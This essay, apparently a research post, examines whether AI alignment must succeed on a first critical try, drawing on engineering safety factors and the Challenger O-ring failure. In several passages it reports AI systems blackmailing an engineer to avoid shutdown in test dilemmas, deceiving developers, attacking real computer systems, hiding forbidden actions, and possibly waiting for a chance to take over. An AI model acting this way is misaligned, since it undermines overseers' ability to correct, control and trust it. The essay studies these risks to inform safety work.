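Whether a failure would be permanent and whether it is likely are separate questions. Carlsmith gives the example of a small, novel science experiment near a supervolcano. If the experiment set off an eruption that killed everyone, nobody would learn from the mistake. It may still be reasonable to go ahead, because the evidence suggests such an eruption is extremely unlikely. If the evidence were more ambiguous and the chance of disaster were 10%, the experiment would be far too risky.

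Permanence does affect how people can choose a margin, though. If a factor of safety of 1.5 had proved too low, the Air Corps could have raised it after some crashes. When the first failure would be permanent, nobody can correct the margin afterward, so it has to be wide enough from the start.

There may also be more than one critical try. Carlsmith notes that after people build one safe AI, someone might build a more powerful one. In a comment on *Irretrievability*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, said he expects several critical tries because each generation of AI will help build the next.

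Small risks add up over many tries. If each of fifty tries has an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance that all fifty succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. For a 99% chance of fifty successes, the risk on each try would have to be about 1 in 5,000. Kokotajlo considers much larger risks. Two tries with a one-in-three chance of failure each leave a 44% chance of success.

These figures assume that the tries are independent. If most of the risk comes from a flaw that all the systems would share, getting through the first try is good evidence that the later ones will go well too, and the total risk is lower. The number of tries may also be limited. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, expects them to end either in a catastrophe or when people hand over to AIs that can deal with the problem properly.

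If the tries never end, the risk per try has to fall quickly enough to leave a chance of never failing. If it starts at 1% and halves with each try, that chance is about 98%. But if the risk is 1% on the first try, half of 1% on the second, a third of 1% on the third and so on, eventual failure is certain, because the sum of the risks grows without limit.

### What people can learn from weaker systems

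Most of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics is about the third premise. Developers train an AI by letting it act and correcting its mistakes. *AGI Ruin* points out that they can't do this with mistakes that kill everyone, so they have to train in safe conditions and hope that the results hold in dangerous ones. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The same person might repay the ten dollars and steal the billion, because they can tell when stealing is worth it.

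Kokotajlo regards this as a huge difference from ordinary engineering, because an AI, unlike a rocket, might try to work out whether it is in a test.

*AGI Ruin* also argues that many problems will appear late. One of them is deception, where an AI behaves well to mislead its developers. Yudkowsky guesses that around half of the problems would first appear after AIs had begun to deceive people. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them accurately and find solutions that still worked in the real situation.

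Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments. He thinks Yudkowsky often blurs the two. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, and they can study deception before it becomes dangerous. Solving deception would let them go on to study the later problems, which hardly matter if it remains unsolved. He also sees no need for a sudden leap from safe to dangerous systems, since developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases.

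Marks similarly thinks the chance of catastrophe at each level of ability depends heavily on what people do with weaker AIs beforehand, including alignment research, strengthening the world's defences and getting the AIs to do useful research. The benefit depends on how much time people have, how well they use it and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones.

Yudkowsky replies that he never said people could learn nothing, and that the question is whether they will learn enough. NASA learned a lot from earlier probes, and Mars Observer would have failed sooner without that knowledge, but it still failed. He doesn't think gradual progress guarantees that people will learn enough. He compares it to the German invasion of France, when battalions crossed the border one after another and France still had no time to rebuild its defences.

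This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks experiments settle the matter, but it doesn't address how much researchers can learn from them. Marks makes the same complaint about the post. Gradual training should help a lot if each AI resembles the one before it in the ways that matter. But a small increase in ability could make a hopeless takeover feasible. A model that had been waiting for that moment would have looked safe at every earlier step, unless researchers could detect its intentions.

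Christiano also concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures may not force them to solve it in time. Even if researchers have good experiments available, developers could press ahead without doing enough of them.

### Evidence on how alignment training carries over

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an AI really could succeed in going rogue. His approach starts by making the AI follow instructions on safe inputs. Researchers can't safely test the most dangerous inputs, but they can test whether good behaviour carries over from one safe situation to another.

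In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested ways of training older Claude models to behave well in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas only reduced this to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples to about 1%.

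The researchers then trained the model on conversations that were less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This achieved the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. In another experiment, they used documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, along with stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

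The results depended heavily on the quality of the training data. Claude had rewritten the advice in the conversations to fit the constitution better, and without this step the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. Passing the test could also be misleading. Anthropic had trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

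There is also some evidence that improvements carry over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems, so the experiment doesn't address problems that first appear in more capable systems.

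Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so researchers may find it harder to notice when training has failed to generalise.

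Alignment training thus carries over some of the time, and researchers are learning what makes this more likely. But none of these models could have disempowered humanity, so the experiments don't test the shift that worries Yudkowsky. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence on whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

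### First attempts that worked

People sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example and explains that engineers usually manage this by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to learn from. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the Apollo 10 crew flew their lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back.

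Kokotajlo replies that researchers understand AI much less well than the Apollo engineers understood physics and engineering. Yudkowsky thinks that good engineers succeed at one-off projects mainly by choosing ones that should work for well-understood reasons. Their difficult job is then to make sure nothing unexpected goes wrong. He compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had many working recipes but did not know why they worked.

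The comparison with Apollo counts against AI developers, but good physics is not enough, since NASA also had it for Mars Observer. Yudkowsky chose his examples to illustrate failure, so they are a poor guide to how often first attempts fail. One of them, Viking 1, was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it worked for six years before the faulty update.

Jackson Wagner, a former aerospace engineer, estimated in a comment on *Irretrievability* that about half of the cubesats (very small satellites, often university projects) launched up to around 2009 never made contact or went silent within days. Experienced teams would presumably have done better, so "usually fails" seems too strong for new engineering in general, though it is plausible when the builders have neither a sound theory nor relevant experience. AI developers have a lot of experience with weaker systems, so the fourth premise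 depends partly on how much of it applies to stronger ones.

### Wider margins or no attempt

Someone who accepts that failure would be permanent, but thinks researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems, could reasonably conclude that developers need very wide margins. Developers might stop well short of dangerous abilities, test more than seems necessary and use several independent safeguards. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires the further claim that present understanding is too poor for any such precautions to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The history of engineering makes this claim plausible but doesn't establish it.

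Refusing to build superintelligence also works only if everyone refuses. *AGI Ruin* itself warned that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. Christiano considers stopping powerful AI a difficult policy problem because it requires a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear.

Kokotajlo suggests making less depend on a single untested attempt. Developers could run large, realistic tests that the AI can't recognise as tests, so that real use is less of a first try. They could also add layers of monitoring and backup safeguards, so that a failure is less likely to be catastrophic. He still puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies continue with their current plans, partly because competition makes them unwilling to pause for long. The backup safeguards would also have to keep working when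 the AI fails, unlike Viking 1's radio link, which the original error cut off.

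## Whether a safety factor can work without a model of failure

Wide margins and backup safeguards both depend on engineers knowing how a system could fail. NASA thought the booster joints of the space shuttle Challenger had both a margin and a backup. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

Each space shuttle booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint between cases, and putty shielded them from the burning gas. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reports that neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings. In a 1977 test, engineers filled a case with water at about 1.5 times the pressure of a burning motor. The steel held, so the case had a factor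 of safety in the ordinary sense. But the pressure bent the joint open, although the design calculations had predicted that it would close.

From November 1981, some rings came back from flights partly eroded. In 1984 Thiokol calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches (2.3 mm) of rubber, and a laboratory test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted this as a safety margin and kept flying, although the two figures differ by a factor of only about 1.06. In April 1985 a ring in one of the nozzle joints eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The calculation had assumed that the ring would seal, but this ring never sealed.

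Officials also claimed a much larger margin, a safety factor of three, because erosion on a flight in January 1985 had reached a third of a ring's radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the commission's report, compares this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed and it has no safety factor. The O-rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion meant that engineers had misunderstood the joint.

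Thiokol had a mathematical model of erosion, but it rested on a curve fitted to data from a similar material. Some data points were twice as high as the curve and others half as high. Feynman concluded that this scatter alone made erosion twice as deep as predicted unsurprising.

The supposed factor of three also covered only the depth of erosion. A seal can fail without eroding if cold makes the rubber stiff and slow to spring back. In Thiokol's tests, a ring at 100°F (38°C) stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger took off, and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F.

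### How NASA came to accept the damage

The commission blamed managers who had played down the problem, had kept raising the amount of damage they would accept and had overridden their engineers. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes starting with a similar view and giving it up while writing her 1996 book on the launch decision. She studied three apparent rule violations and found that NASA's rules allowed all of them. For example, the commission was angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document issued after an extra engineering review.

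Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. After a flight with damaged O-rings, engineers would treat the damage as a sign of danger, analyse it and then classify it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical standard, and a successful flight turned it into a precedent for the next decision. Managers and engineers reached these judgements together, and the engineers who opposed the final launch had prepared the earlier risk assessments.

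Feynman compared the flights to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is little reason to expect to survive the next. Vaughan rejects the comparison because NASA's staff had analysed the damage and sincerely believed it was safe to fly. This defends their honesty well but their reasoning less well, since Feynman's complaint was that they believed an analysis they should have doubted. If Vaughan is right, honest people who follow the rules can still use up a safety margin without noticing.

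By the night before the launch, the burden of proof had also shifted. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, NASA's booster managers objected, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. In *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, another chapter of the commission's report, Thiokol's vice president of engineering explained that his team had ended up trying to prove that the motor would not work. The team couldn't prove this because earlier joints had held despite being damaged.

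### Four conditions for a meaningful margin

The O-rings suggest four conditions that a safety factor has to meet:

- Load and capacity are on the same scale.
- Engineers have a model of how the system fails.
- They have data on how much load and capacity vary.
- The load does not respond to the margin.

A beam's load and strength are both forces, so an engineer can divide one by the other. A capability buffer compares a test score with a level of danger, and it isn't obvious that these belong on one scale. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes capability thresholds as a proxy for risk that often omits external factors, such as who is trying to cause harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one. The paper proposes expected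 harm as the common measure for cyber and biological misuse.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups a year attempt an attack, each with a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If a model raises the chance of success to 3%, it adds 200 expected deaths a year. With a hundred groups instead of ten, the same model adds 2,000. Expected harm provides a single scale, but the result depends as much on guesses about the attackers as on the model's test score.

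For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues use the observed rate of AI progress instead. That rate is easier to check against a threshold, which is why people could compare Anthropic's indicator of 1.97 with its threshold of 2. But nobody knows how much danger corresponds to a doubling.

In alignment, the load might be how much an AI could gain by misbehaving, and the capacity might be how much temptation it can resist, but neither has a unit or an agreed scale. Anthropic's researchers could measure how often a model resorted to blackmail in a test, but that is like knowing how many beams break under one truck without knowing how much heavier the next one will be.

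Capability buffers rest on a better model of failure than alignment work does, at least for what they were designed to cover. A developer can estimate both how much a model's capabilities will grow between tests and how much ability the tests miss (the elicitation gap). It is less clear how ability leads to actual harm. In alignment, researchers can partly explain why good behaviour fails to carry over to new situations, but they have no theory that predicts from a model's training what it would do if it could take over.

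The same factor of safety can go with very different chances of failure, depending on how much load and strength vary. Developers have some data on how growth rates and elicitation gains vary, though the ranges are wide. Alignment tests are easy to repeat, so researchers can collect plenty of data under test conditions. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, they can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such trials. This gives no information about situations unlike the trials, including those in which misbehaviour would succeed.

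Safety measures sometimes change the load, even without an opponent, though strengthening a bridge does not change the wind. Before each shuttle flight, technicians checked the O-rings by pumping air between them, and NASA raised the pressure of this test to make it more reliable. The air blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. The share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints was 12% at a test pressure of 50 pounds per square inch, 56% at 100 pounds and 88% at 200.

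People who want to misuse an AI model will look for gaps in its safeguards, and developers under commercial pressure may use up the room a buffer leaves. A misaligned AI that is trying to get round its safeguards could be worse, because it might work out which one is weakest, and strengthening the others would then achieve little. An AI that merely makes mistakes is more like an ordinary load.

Capability buffers therefore partly meet the conditions, and a developer can improve them by measuring growth and elicitation better. At present, a claim that an AI's alignment has a safety factor of ten would have no definite meaning.

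### Raising an alert after a model reaches it

Google can update an alert threshold after a model reaches it. This resembles NASA's decisions in that the standard changes just after something exceeds it. But Google expects models to reach its alert thresholds, while NASA never expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. An early alert may only show that the buffer was wider than necessary.

In the worked example of a buffer, the alarm is at 25 and the threshold is at 100. If careful experiments showed that better elicitation multiplied scores by only 1.5 instead of 2, it would be sound to raise the alarm to 100 ÷ (1.5 × 2), or about 33. That calculation would be just as valid if no model had yet reached 25.

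Suppose a company has no such evidence and raises the alarm threshold by 40% whenever a model reaches it without causing harm. After four increases, the threshold is 96. Each increase looks modest compared with the previous threshold, but together they have used up almost the entire buffer.

Feynman found this kind of drift in the shuttle's main engines. The original rule required two sample engines to each run for twice the certified time without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA limited them to 1,375 seconds at full power, the earliest time at which inspectors had found a crack. Keeping the factor of two would have halved that limit. Some people then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

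Google's rule can therefore be legitimate recalibration, but much depends on how the company uses it. It would help if Google left the critical level unchanged, compared each new alert level with the original as well as the previous one, and made those who want to raise the alert level supply the evidence. Vaughan's history suggests that formal review is not enough, because NASA had several layers of it.

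### Whether ordinary engineering practice is enough

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued on Twitter in 2021 that AI developers would succeed if they adopted safety practices common in other engineering professions. He called the wholesale rejection of those practices one of the dumbest mistakes a group of very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he called for a written specification, perhaps hundreds of pages long, with specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each area of use.

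Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* by describing how his former colleagues built devices such as guidance systems for nuclear missiles. He says they knew exactly what a device had to do and the conditions it would face. Their models predicted its performance from the properties of its parts, and they checked those models against measurements from many tests. They derived redundancy and engineering margins from these models. Meticulous assembly and the organisation's investigations of near misses supported this work.

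Byrnes argues that AGI currently meets none of these requirements. He imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as successfully as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. Such an AI would be valuable because it could do things that nobody had specified.

Byrnes still thinks engineering practice is relevant to AI developers. His colleagues built an instrument for a probe that flew into the Sun's outer atmosphere, where it had to work the first time, and it did. He thinks developers will eventually need to understand AGI as deeply as his colleagues understood that instrument. A specification might describe an AI's motives rather than its actions, but he says he doesn't know how to write or test such a specification.

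Achiam's view fits present systems better than this suggests. One commenter on the post pointed out that much chatbot safety work already consists of writing long specifications, which grow as the models improve. Another proposed starting with narrow tasks, such as making a single response from a language model resist a certain kind of hack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track when people will eventually drive it fast in cold rain, where it could be useless even if it was extremely reliable on the track. Narrow targets are still useful when a system will be used only under narrow conditions, which a developer can sometimes ensure.

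A different suggestion was to use the methods of Nancy Leveson, an expert on accidents in complex systems. With these methods, engineers list the outcomes they must prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them, then design controls to keep it out of those states, without having to specify everything the system should do. For an AI, a control might be a simple, isolated switch that cuts the power to a data centre. Engineers understand switches well, so they could set a meaningful margin for it. They would still have to know when to use the switch and keep the AI from interfering with it.

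Another hope is that many mostly aligned AIs would catch the occasional bad one. If an AI and its monitor each fail independently once in 1,000 times, both fail together once in a million. If they share a flaw, the rate of joint failure could be close to once in 1,000. The second O-ring in NASA's shuttle booster joints had this weakness, because the bending that threatened the first ring could also pull the metal away from the second. In December 1982 NASA formally stopped counting the second ring as a full backup, but many managers went on treating it as one.

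### The case for a factor without a theory

Engineers used safety factors long before they had good theories of failure, so it may be unfair to demand such a theory from AI developers. Doorn and Hansson call safety factors indispensable where meaningful probabilities are lacking. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes such rules as ways to reach reasonable decisions from incomplete data. On this view, a developer that has to decide now should leave a generous safety margin, even if it can't prove how large the margin should be.

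This is a strong argument for having some buffer, but a much weaker one for any particular number. The early safety factors came from experience with real structures, and society could bear the failures. Rocket engineers had similar evidence. Feynman cited a study of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 of which failed, and thought that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. But NASA's managers put the shuttle's risk at 1 in 100,000.

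Developers can calibrate a capability buffer in much the same way, provided the threshold is well short of catastrophe. After each round of tests, they can check whether growth and elicitation stayed within the allowance, and widen it if they didn't. They can also learn from alignment failures in weaker models. But they can't collect a record of attempted takeovers and adjust the margin afterwards. Byrnes gives the example of a fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, would not show that the full-sized one was safe. The comparison holds if alignment fails suddenly at some level of ability, but is less apt if smaller failures give warning first.

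### Safety reserves and safety cases

An earlier attempt to bring safety factors into machine learning avoided the problem of scale by comparing one risk with another. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, adapted the engineering idea of safety reserves, and Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, developed it further. They write R(h, θ) for the expected harm from a model h under unknown conditions θ, and R*(θ) for the lowest harm that any model could achieve if its designers knew the conditions. The designer then picks the model that makes the worst ratio as small as possible:

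minimise over h: the maximum over θ of R(h, θ) ÷ R*(θ)

Suppose the best achievable error rates are 1% in good weather and 4% in fog. A model with rates of 1% and 12% has ratios of 1 and 3 to those best rates, so its worst ratio is 3. Another model with rates of 2% and 6% has ratios of 2 and 1.5, so its worst ratio is 2. The method selects the second model, which makes more errors in good weather but fewer in fog. Designers can use the difference between a model's error rate and the best achievable rate instead of the ratio.

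The method protects only against conditions that the designer includes. If nobody thinks of snow, the worst ratio does not cover it. Varshney and Alemzadeh also warn that where training data are sparse, a model's output depends on assumptions built into the learning method. Even a case's distance from the boundary between two answers, a common measure of confidence, then means little. They recommend sending unusual cases to a person, which works only if there is time.

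A broader approach is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and builders of tall buildings have since adopted them. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, assess how confident they are in it and maintain it throughout the system's life. Google's framework calls for a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level.

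For AI, a safety case has a clear advantage over a single number. A developer can give a measured margin for the growth in test scores, rely on separate evidence for its filters and admit that it has no good model of how alignment might fail. Critics can then attack the weakest step. But a safety case can't supply a missing theory, and readers can miss a gap in a long document as easily as one behind a number. Vaughan found that engineers in the shuttle programme began each flight review with thick packs of charts and day-long arguments. By the time the assessment reached the top level, it was down to two pages and ten minutes and no longer included the contradictory data.
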